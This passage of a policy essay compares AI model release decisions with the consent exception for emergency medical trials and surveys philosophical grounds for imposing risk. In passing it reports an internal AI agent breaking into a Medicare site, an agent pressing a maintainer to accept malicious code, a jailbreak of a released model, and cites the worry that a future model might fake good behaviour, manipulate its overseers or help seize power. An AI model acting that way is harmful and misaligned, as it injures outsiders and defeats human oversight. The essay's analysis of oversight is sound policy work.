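It is difficult to say more, because researchers seldom record what they changed. Many consultations may have led to small improvements that went unrecorded. CIRCARE's list of docket filings on PolyHeme shows how little an outsider could follow at the time. The materials from San Diego's consultation in the summer of 2003 appear in a filing of February 2005, nine months after the local trial began. Without a record of changes, outsiders cannot distinguish researchers who listened from those who did not.

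### Advice and permission

The most general reply to these charges is that critics expect too much of consultation. Neal Dickert and Jeremy Sugarman, two physicians who work on research ethics, distinguish community consultation, in which a community gives advice, from community consent, which would give it the authority to permit or forbid a trial. In a 2005 article, they proposed that consultation should aim for better protection for participants, greater benefits, legitimacy and shared responsibility. On this view, a consultation has not failed just because most patients had never heard of it or because no vote took place.

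The distinction is right, and the FDA made the same one when it refused to give communities a veto. A neighbour at a town hall has no authority to accept a risk for an unconscious stranger, and treating the meeting as consent would give the neighbour that power. But in the survey that found 5% awareness, 45% of respondents regarded consultation and public notice as a reasonable substitute for the patient's consent. An organizer who lets people leave a meeting with that belief has misled them about their role, even if everything else in the presentation is true.

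But the distinction does not excuse a consultation that could not have changed anything. Advice is worth asking for only if it might change what the recipient does, and legitimacy, one of Dickert and Sugarman's goals, depends on that possibility. A board that approves a trial despite some residents' objections has still consulted them genuinely if it understood the objections, had the power to act on them, and can explain why it did not. The PolyHeme consultation was token on the hospital phase, however many meetings and surveys were held, because many residents did not receive an accurate account of that phase and so had no chance to object to it.

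PAMPer is harder to judge. Its publicity reached hardly any of the people it later enrolled, yet the researchers tested a familiar treatment, changed nothing about hospital care, and had an outcome that patients welcomed. The process did almost nothing to help patients avoid the trial. Whether it gave the boards useful advice depends on what they learned from the random telephone calls and what they would have done if the response had been hostile. The interviews with patients cannot show either of these things.

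If consultation is only advice, it also cannot justify enrolling patients the way consent does in ordinary research. Enrolling an unconscious patient has to be justified mainly by the other conditions of the emergency exception. Once a patient in the PolyHeme trial reached a hospital with blood available, one of those conditions no longer held, and public support could not have made up for that.

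## What can stand in for consent?

Anyone who imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it needs a justification other than consent. Philosophers have proposed several, usually for risks from cars, aircraft and factories. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to have other people endanger one's health or property, and asks when other considerations may override it. Without exceptions, this right would forbid driving through a town.

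### Ten factories and one vote

Suppose a town has ten districts of 100 people each and plans to build a factory in each district. Each factory would save every resident of the town $10 a year but pollute the air in its own district. The people in that district would each want at least $40 a year to put up with the risk.

If every resident can veto every factory, the town builds none. Each factory would save everyone $10, but the people living near it would face a risk they consider as bad as losing $40, so they would refuse. If the town built all ten factories, one in each district, everyone would save $100 and face a $40 risk, leaving them $60 better off. Hansson warns that such vetoes create "a society of stalemates". A single vote on all ten factories would help, but if each resident still had a veto, one with an unusual fear of smoke could block the plan.

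Under majority voting, each factory passes by 900 votes to 100, so the town gets its factories. But each would pass by the same margin if the town put all ten in one district. If the risks simply add up, each person there would save $100 but face risks they value at $400, and so end up $300 worse off, while everyone else would gain $100. Adding up gains and losses does not reveal the problem either, since the town comes out $60,000 ahead under both plans.

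Giving extra votes to people with more at stake would not protect the unlucky district. Angell and Huseby (2020) defend such weighting in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. Their proposal stops two people with slight preferences from overruling a third whose life the decision could ruin. In the town, however, each person in the district loses only three times as much as each of the others gains, and the others outnumber them nine to one. Angell and Huseby also hold that nobody may sacrifice some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases. That principle might protect the district, but it would do so by limiting what people may decide by vote.

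### Would they have agreed?

Doctors already act on guesses about what patients would want. They give an unconscious stranger a needed blood transfusion, for example, because the patient would surely agree if awake. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) examines two reasons to doubt that such hypothetical consent justifies anything. One is that consent has its effect only when somebody gives it, just as a runner who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal. The other is that the patient would agree for a reason, such as wanting to live, and this reason seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

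Enoch answers that people care about autonomy in two ways. They want their lives to fit their own deepest commitments, which Enoch calls non-alienation, and they want to be the ones who decide, which Enoch calls sovereignty. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. If relatives tell a doctor that an unconscious patient is a Jehovah's Witness and the doctor withholds blood, the treatment fits the patient's commitments even though the patient is not deciding anything at the time.

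An AI developer is in a weaker position than this doctor because it does not know the people its model will affect and cannot ask their relatives. The claim that any rational person would agree is hard to defend, since Hansson points out that philosophers have not found one rule for decisions under risk that everyone in an imaginary negotiation would follow. A cautious person and a bold one may both be reasonable and give opposite answers, so whoever describes the imaginary people largely determines what they agree to.

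The political philosopher David Estlund proposes a bolder version called normative consent, on which a refusal has no effect if refusing would be wrong. *Normative consent and authority* considers the objection that this cannot bind people who never had an opportunity to refuse, as is true of most affected non-users. It suggests that they are bound too if refusing would have been wrong. But somebody would still have to show that refusing a particular AI release is wrong, and a developer is badly placed to judge that about its own product.

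### A fair exchange of risks

Drivers endanger one another, and most of them accept this because they want to drive too. Hansson extends the idea to people who exchange different risks. Someone may live near a factory whose product they never use, while a stranger far away lives near a factory that makes something the first person needs. Each may gain from a system that allows both factories.

A system can benefit everyone and still be plainly unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore proposes that people may face a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their own advantage. In the town, this rule would allow one factory per district. It might also allow ten in one district if the other residents paid enough. Payments of $34 each would only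 cover the district's losses, so the other residents would have to pay more to give the district a fair share of the benefits.

This is the most attractive of the proposals for everyday risks, but its weakness is that somebody has to work out who benefits and who is harmed. The town's residents knew what each factory would save and whom it would harm, but nobody has comparable figures for a frontier model. The maintainer whom an AI agent pressed to accept malicious code may also save hours of work with a chatbot, or may never use one. A developer can always say that the benefits will eventually reach everyone, and Hansson's rule, which is explicitly preliminary, does not specify who should check whether this is true.

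### Could anyone reasonably object?

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a theory of right and wrong, requires that people be able to justify their actions to each person affected. An action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Different people's complaints cannot be added together, so it would be wrong to kill one person to spare ten million others a slight discomfort.

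Scanlon's followers disagree about how to apply this to risk. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Frick chooses the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view). Others compare the expected outcomes (the *ex post* view) and choose the first, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who cannot use one leg. Scanlon first held the *ex post* view but later changed position (Rüger 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*).

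Rüger objects to Frick's view with a story about 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot at the one weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong boxes and leave those hostages with fairly minor permanent injuries. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we must save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, and each has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at that box. Frick's view then recommends letting the person in it die. Rüger finds it absurd that hiding the victim's identity should matter so much. The objection has some force for AI because developers seldom know whom a release will hurt, and that ignorance should not make the release easier to justify.

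The *ex post* view seems to forbid too much, including air travel. Aircraft parts occasionally fall on people who never fly, and an injured person's complaint is stronger than a passenger's complaint about losing a holiday. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that compensation can solve this problem. Suppose that ten million people live under flight paths and each has a one in a million chance of serious injury, so that about ten get hurt. For $5 million, airlines could pay 50 cents to everyone at risk, or $500,000 to each of the ten. Before anyone is hurt, the two schemes have the same expected value for each person. But it would be callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that the 50 cents was enough compensation. If full compensation makes up for the injury, the farmer no longer has a stronger complaint than the passengers, and the flights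 may continue.

Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they live with. This seems right, since living under a threat is a burden even for those who escape injury. But all these theories are limited as substitutes for consent because they rely on what a person in a certain position could reasonably say. A company could work through the whole argument without hearing from anyone in that position.

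### Who may decide for other people?

Representatives can give permission on other people's behalf. *Economic support to improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes in South Africa* describes a trial in which researchers told all patients about the study but did not ask those in the intervention clinics for written consent. A subcommittee of elected city councillors gave permission in the urban district, and ward councillors and traditional leaders gave it in rural areas, as "guardians" of their communities. An ethics committee separately approved the waiver. The researchers considered the trial very low risk, so the trial does not show that a councillor could authorize exposing people to serious danger.

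Elected representatives have a better claim to decide for others than a company does, because voters can remove them, but their authority is hard to trace back to consent. John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it, but Enoch observes that many people have never agreed to the authority of their state. A legislature can also do what the town's majority did and put every factory in one district, and it represents only its own citizens. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) discuss a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the sky to cool the planet, giving some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Even if Americans voted for the project, people in the countries with worse storms would have no say.

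Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, wherever they live. In the political theorist Robert Goodin's version, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. The rival all-subjected principle gives votes only to people who are subject to the laws being decided, which would exclude most foreigners. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude that the all-subjected principle needs to be supplemented by the all-affected principle.

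According to *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but it defeats the principle's original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. Giving people a voice also may not protect them, since all the town's residents voted and the unlucky district still lost. Fung and Gray also describe more modest uses of the principle. Affected people might have a right to speak, or decision-makers might have a duty to review the effects on them. A group that suffers serious effects but has no influence would be a warning that something is wrong. These uses are less than Goodin wants, but organizations could adopt them now.

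### Fair procedure and unchecked power

When people cannot agree on the right decision, they may still agree on a fair way to make it. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed this idea for health insurers and public health systems that cannot pay for every treatment. Their framework, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions. The decision-maker must publish its decisions and reasons, and it must rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant. People must be able to challenge a decision and have it revised in light of new evidence. Finally, some form of regulation must enforce the other three conditions.

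A patient who loses an appeal may then still have reason to accept the result. But an insurer divides a shared budget among its own members, and somebody has to do that. Nobody gave an AI developer the job of deciding which risks a foreign government agency should face, so the developer could publish excellent reasons and hear every appeal and still be the wrong body to decide.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) explains why this matters even if nobody gets hurt. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tires of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old, whose family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test". Companies had moved such tests to Arizona to avoid stricter rules in California, and no law required them to consult residents.

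Maheshwari and Nyholm call this domination. A company dominates people if it can endanger them at will and with impunity, and they can neither control its power nor easily get away from it. On this view, a careful company still dominates people who are safe only because it chooses to be careful. The remedy is external control of the company's power. Domination comes in degrees, so partial controls are worth having.

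### What consultation can do

In *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (2024), Largent, Joffe and colleagues recommend consulting community members in trials that use the minimal-risk waiver, even though the law does not require it. They argue that consultation shows respect for patients, helps researchers learn which trade-offs people accept, builds trust, and reveals burdens that an ethics committee may miss.

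A trial of longer dialysis sessions illustrates the last benefit. Clinics in one group gave new patients sessions of at least 4.25 hours, compared with the usual average of about 3.5. The trial stopped early because too few patients received the longer sessions. The researchers thought this was mainly because patients did not want to stay longer than others at the same clinic. They later suggested that more consultation might have led to a better design. By contrast, former patients improved the materials for a stroke trial. They worried that a handout describing usual care as inferior might hinder recovery, so they revised it until they were satisfied.

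Largent and colleagues want researchers to consult early enough that they can still change the study or drop the plan to waive consent. They recognize that some researchers will consult only for show, but argue that a few people acting in bad faith are no reason to give up a useful practice. They do not want a legal requirement because they fear researchers would treat it as a formality. Their position is reasonable for low-risk trials, because a poor consultation does limited harm and a review board still has to approve the study. It is weaker for AI releases, which may carry serious risks and have no such board. The people affected by an AI release are also harder to identify than the patients in one trial that Largent and colleagues describe, where health-insurance records could be used to identify about 80,000 eligible patients.

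Even when people are consulted early, they can change a study only by convincing the researchers. When authorization is required, a refusal is binding even if those who want to proceed find the reasons unconvincing. Only authorization can therefore give people control over a risk, and it must come from someone entitled to decide for them. A developer cannot create that entitlement by holding a workshop and letting participants vote.

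### Acceptance is not proof

Researchers can measure whether people accept a decision, but that does not show whether people have good reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two corresponding senses of legitimacy. For the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if its people believe in its authority, which researchers can investigate with a survey. In the moral sense, a government is legitimate only if its power is justified. When researchers test whether people accept a vote they have lost, they are measuring legitimacy in Weber's sense.

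High approval can come from people who bear none of the risk. In the town, 90% of residents would approve of putting every factory in one district. Approval can also rest on poor information, as it may have in the PolyHeme consultation, or come from an unrepresentative sample. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial* reports that 97% of people in its small online survey called the planned trial important or very important, and that fewer than 4% had concerns about waiving consent. The trial may well have been justified, but that depends on its risks and benefits and on who approved it.

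Acceptance still matters, because widespread anger is often the first sign that a decision has wronged someone, and a rule that nobody accepts is hard to enforce. The political theorist David Beetham argues that power is legitimate if one can justify it in terms of people's own beliefs. This brings the two senses of legitimacy closer together, but a survey that asks only whether people approve still cannot establish whether power is legitimate.

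### Six tests

None of these grounds fully replaces consent, but each points to something that a decision about other people's risks should provide. The table restates these requirements as questions about an AI release.

| Test | Question | Ground it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Does every group that would bear much of the risk, including affected non-users, take part or have a representative? | Inclusion of affected interests; fair exchange of risks |
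| Accurate information | Do the participants get an accurate account of the release, including its most disputed risks? | Hypothetical consent; justifiability to each person |
| Timing | Do they take part while the developer can still change or cancel the release? | Fair procedure |
| Power | Can someone independent of the developer, with authority to act for the people at risk, refuse the release or set binding conditions? | Authorization |
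| Accountability | Must the decision-maker give public reasons and answer to a body that can impose penalties? | Fair procedure |
| Reversibility | If the release does serious harm, can someone stop it and make good the losses? | Justifiability to each person |

A process that reaches users but no affected non-users fails the test of reach, however many users take part. A developer's promise to listen fails the test of power, because the developer can break it. A process that fails only the test of power may still be a good consultation, but it is not authorization. Passing all six tests would not prove that a release is safe, because a legitimate body can make a bad decision.

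The reversibility test is hardest to pass for the gravest harms. Money can replace lost income but not a life, and withdrawing a model does not undo the harm it has already caused. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that where money cannot compensate for a harm but repair is possible, it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair. A developer should therefore work out before release what harm it could repair, rather than rely on a general promise to pay.

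## How are frontier releases decided, and does the emergency exception fit them?

A company can usually decide on its own to release a frontier model, while a sponsor that wants to test a drug on unconscious patients in the United States needs permission from a review board and the FDA.

The large developers have written policies for release decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds at which the company has to take further precautions. One threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Google DeepMind has similar thresholds, and the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the two on machine-learning research as not reached (FutureSearch,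 2026). Both companies wrote their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one.

A model card, or system card, is a document in which a developer publishes a new model's test results and describes its safeguards. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover several models, including some it has not released. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review process before internal deployment and a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the risk assessment.

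Outsiders often test a model before its release, on terms the developer has agreed to. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, for example, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for ten business days (METR, 2026). It ran a few tests but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR took no payment. It drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. Such testing can catch a careless claim, but METR had no power to hold back the model.

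Developers can limit who receives a model at first. In October 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to selected key institutions in early April of that year so that they could prepare for a wider release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* dates the model's first deployment within Anthropic to 24 February, about six weeks before those institutions received it.

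Internal use is easy to overlook because nobody announces it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues warn in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that companies may run their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare site was an internal system. The first decision that exposes outsiders to a model may therefore come weeks or months before the decision to release it.

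### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report before they publicly deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The report must cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, its tests and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027, according to AI Futures Notes. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026.

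The EU AI Act sets a lower bar. Kierans and colleagues explain that it presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the authorities, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and protect it against theft. According to Enterprise DNA, European regulators have been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover since 2 August 2026.

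None of these duties requires a developer to consult the public, including people who are affected by its AI systems but don't use them.

US federal policy is harder to describe, because the government's practice has gone further than its published rules. In May 2026, large developers agreed to share models with the government before release, and the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may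 then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners, whom the government may help choose.

The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) concluded that the government had no veto and that developers still controlled when they released their models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models that were already in use. Later in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called OpenAI head Sam Altman to warn against releasing GPT-5.6 to the public without approval.

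Officials finalized the testing framework in August, but the public still could not read it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to people in Australia or Britain, whose agencies might want to test a model before it affects them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out, and that a coalition from left and right wants the rules published.

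The FDA, by contrast, published a draft of the emergency exception and answered the objections in print, but people cannot raise such objections to a framework they have not seen.

### Is a system card a form of public disclosure?

Like the public disclosure before an emergency trial, a system card describes risks and safeguards. But it normally appears with the model, too late for an objection to prevent the release, and almost no one outside the field reads it. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, and a hospital manager could hardly work out from it whether the hospital's computers had become less safe.

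Such documents can still be candid. The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of them, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. One concerned classifiers, programs that stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. They did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Few companies volunteer such information. But the public learned of the gap only in August, too late to do anything about it.

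The same report disclosed less about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

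Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and the difference mattered only because 2 was the company's threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and judged that the report had understated the acceleration.

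METR separately estimated that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

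With a range that wide, the August sentence may have been true, but it wrongly left out the doubt that Anthropic had recorded in the private version. METR had found a related weakness in an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for the models concerned, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Part of that evidence was a staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

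Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusions either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This is a better reason for secrecy than a drug company usually has, because faster competitors may put the public at more risk, while a rival that copies a blood substitute does bystanders no harm. The FDA told sponsors who wanted secrecy not to use the emergency exception. Applying that answer to AI could force developers to publish instructions for building dangerous systems.

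Some evidence will therefore have to stay confidential, but somebody outside the company must be able to see it and act on it, as the FDA can when it halts a drug trial. METR can see much of the evidence but cannot act on it, and its access depends on the company. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It neither used the veto nor redacted anything, but readers should not have to rely on such restraint.

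### The analogy, condition by condition

The table compares an emergency trial with a typical public release of a frontier model. Every emergency trial has a limited location and a limited number of participants. The emergency exception does not formally require these limits, but several of the protections depend on them.

| Condition | Emergency trial | Public AI release | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
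| Urgency | The patient may die before anyone can ask | Pressure comes mostly from competition, sometimes from attackers | Rarely |
| No satisfactory alternative | Existing treatments fail many patients | Earlier models remain on sale | Rarely |
| Infeasible consent | The patient is unconscious and nobody could predict who it would be | Nobody can list most affected non-users, though some are easy to find | Mostly |
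| Direct benefit to the person at risk | Each patient has a chance of a better treatment | Some non-users bear risk and gain nothing | Often not |
| Bounded place and number | Named hospitals and a planned number of patients | Often worldwide, with no maximum | Only in a limited release |
| Independent approval | A review board, an outside doctor and the FDA | The developer, with occasional government intervention | Barely |
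| Monitoring | An independent committee sees the results | The developer watches its own systems | In part |
| Later notice | Staff inform the patient or family | The developer may not know whom it has affected | Seldom |
| Withdrawal | A patient can leave and the sponsor can stop | A non-user cannot leave, but the developer can switch off a hosted model | In part |

Since a trial that fails any one condition of the rule cannot go ahead, an ordinary release is not close to qualifying.

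The analogy is strongest on consent, but even there it justifies less than a developer might hope. Most affected non-users are as hard to identify in advance as the next person to have a cardiac arrest, but some can be identified. The executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organizations that need protection from AI-assisted attacks, and a developer could contact many of them. Under the emergency exception, researchers must still ask the people they can reach, even if they cannot ask everyone.

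Urgency means something narrower in medicine than in business. A patient in cardiac arrest has minutes, which is too little time for a public meeting. A developer that fears losing customers to a rival is also in a hurry, but delay does not endanger the people its model puts at risk. Cyber defence may be an exception. By July 2026, the Chinese security company 360 had announced a tool that it said matched the cyber capabilities of Mythos (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). If attackers will soon have an equivalent tool, waiting leaves people exposed. Researchers who use the emergency exception have to define the therapeutic window with scientific evidence, and a developer that claims urgency could likewise say how many weeks it has and why.

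Most people who want a new model already have an alternative, the previous model. The new one may be much better. At its release in June 2026, Anthropic's public model Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, about double the next-best score. But a better model does not make the old one unsatisfactory in the sense the rule requires, just as the promise of PolyHeme did not make hospital blood unsatisfactory.

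The most serious mismatch is in who benefits. In a cardiac-arrest trial, the patient who bears the drug's risk is also the one it might save. In a release, users get the help and the developer gets the revenue, but the risk may fall on a software maintainer who gets neither. The emergency exception forbids putting someone at risk solely for the benefit of others, however many would gain.

A developer could answer that, under the rule, the prospect of benefit is judged beforehand, which is why a trial may give half its patients a placebo. Perhaps the public is in the same position, since nearly everyone may one day benefit from better software or cheaper medicine. This is the best argument for extending the analogy, and for some releases it may succeed. But researchers must have preclinical evidence that the drug could help these particular patients. The claim that everyone will benefit eventually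 is a forecast about the economy, and it doesn't identify who faces the extra risk in the meantime or what they receive for it.

The number of people involved makes this harder to settle. The trial of two sedatives took place at six hospitals, so a board could find out who lived nearby, but Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world on a single day. Taylor's essay in Issues in Science and Technology raises the same problem about the "regulatory sandboxes" in which the EU lets companies test AI under supervision. Limiting the first users helps because the developer knows who they are and can cut them off, but it does not limit whom those users' agents may affect.

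Frontier releases mostly lack independent approval. A company with billions in revenue at stake decides whether its own product is safe enough for other people. Since June 2026, the US government has in practice been able to delay a release, and Lutnick said he had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But the published part of the federal process covers cyber capability and national security, so a model could pass the federal tests and still do harm in schools, courts or elections. Whether such an approval could ever be given on behalf of the people at risk depends on who holds the power to approve and whom they answer to.

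Monitoring ought to be easier for AI than for medicine, because a developer can search the records of its hosted models within hours, whereas a trial team may wait weeks for an outcome. But a release has no comparison group. If break-ins at hospitals rise by a tenth after a new model appears, nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the model caused the rise, because there is no similar set of hospitals that wasn't exposed to it. The developer also monitors its own release, with no counterpart to a trial's independent data monitoring committee.

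Outsiders sometimes fill the gap by chance. Amazon reportedly discovered the jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that led the government to restrict Fable 5 three days after its release. But Amazon had no obligation to look for it, and a review board would not accept a rule that depends on such luck.

Notifying people afterward and letting them withdraw are both harder with a model release because the developer does not know whom it has affected. A hospital can inform a patient once they wake up. After the Medicare break-in, there was at least an identifiable agency to notify, however late, but in less visible cases a developer might not know whom to tell. Non-users also cannot withdraw from a release, because they cannot opt out of living among people who use the model.

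A developer can, however, cut off every user at once if the model runs on its own computers. On 12 June, the day the government's directive arrived, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Few drug trials could stop so quickly. A developer cannot shut off copies of a model that people have downloaded.

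### What delay costs

Requiring more before a release would also harm people who had not consented. If a model can find a dangerous flaw in a hospital's software today, someone may suffer because the developer delayed releasing the model.

Roberts and colleagues made a similar argument against seeking consent in some emergencies, and it has the same weakness when applied to model releases. Before a release, nobody knows whether the model will do more good than harm, so nobody knows whether a delay would withhold benefits or prevent harm.

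AI Futures Notes bases its case for early release on the risk that an AI system might seize power, or help a small group do so, rather than on the benefits to customers. An AI used inside the company helps build a more capable successor and shapes that successor's goals. Testing the successor when it is ready for the public may be too late, because by then it may be able to fake good behaviour or manipulate the people who decide. Delaying public release also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about, which leaves outsiders less time to study the technology and concentrates power in fewer hands. The essay therefore advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

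Misuse is the obvious objection, and the essay's author concedes that delaying a public release probably reduces it in the near term. The author considers the medium-term effect unclear and thinks delay is likely, though not certain, to make things worse in the long run. The author regards the essay's conclusion as tentative and admits that delaying a public release might be a first step towards slowing internal deployment too.

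The essay's main point is persuasive, but it implies that scrutiny should begin earlier. A review that starts when the company is ready to sell a model would have missed both the Medicare break-in and Mythos in February. If the people at risk have a claim to be heard before the release, they also have one before the company gives an untested agent access to the open internet. Starting the review then would also prevent developers from avoiding it simply by keeping a model in-house, which would otherwise be tempting.

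The time that consultation takes is a practical difficulty. Vanderbilt spent a year on consultation and disclosure for the sedative trial. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and METR's summary for Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September. A year-long consultation on each model would end after several newer models had replaced it. A developer could instead consult on a type of release, such as models that can break into computers, and apply the result to each new model of that type. Under the FDA's rule, however, boards approve one trial at a time.

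A last objection is that companies release nearly everything, including spreadsheets and mobile phones, without asking the public. The comparison is fair for a model that mainly writes emails, but it weakens as models become more able to hurt strangers. Much of what people value in a free economy depends on not needing permission, and requiring it for every chatbot update would be absurd. Still, societies already treat products differently according to how far their dangers reach beyond the buyer. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation software, whose makers must document their work throughout and submit it to outside validation. They argue that these requirements made innovation easier by reducing uncertainty about liability. People on the ground never consented to the software in the aircraft above them, but they have a regulator that can keep it out of the air.

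### A model that finds security holes

A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both defenders, who repair them, and attackers, who exploit them. Offering it to defenders first is the most plausible case for an emergency exception in AI.

The events of June 2026 roughly followed this plan. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block searches for security flaws, while trusted organizations kept access to Mythos, the version without them. On 12 June, after the jailbreak, the government barred foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It considered the jailbreak "narrow" and no more useful to attackers than other public models. The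 government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had built a system to detect such attempts, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, but it said this should not become the long-term default. Both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a more predictable process. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" as long as it followed a transparent and fair statutory procedure.

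Giving such a model to defenders alone meets several conditions of the emergency exception. It may be urgent, if attackers are close to having the same capability. Older tools may have missed the flaws for years. The users are few and have agreed to take part, and the developer can watch how they use the model. Many of the people at risk also benefit directly. For example, patients are safer once their hospital has repaired its software, even if they have never heard of the model. The weak points are approval and the choice of partners. Under the executive order, developers and the US government choose the partners together, and neither represents a clinic in another country.

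The wider release is harder to justify. Suppose 10,000 organizations use a program with an undiscovered flaw, and without the new model attackers would eventually break into 5% of them, or 500. Defenders get the model first, find the flaw and publish a repair. By the time everyone else gets the model, 80% of the organizations have installed the repair and are safe. Attackers then use the model to break into 20% of the remaining 2,000, or 400. These numbers are invented, but they show how the risk can shift to organizations that have not installed the repair.

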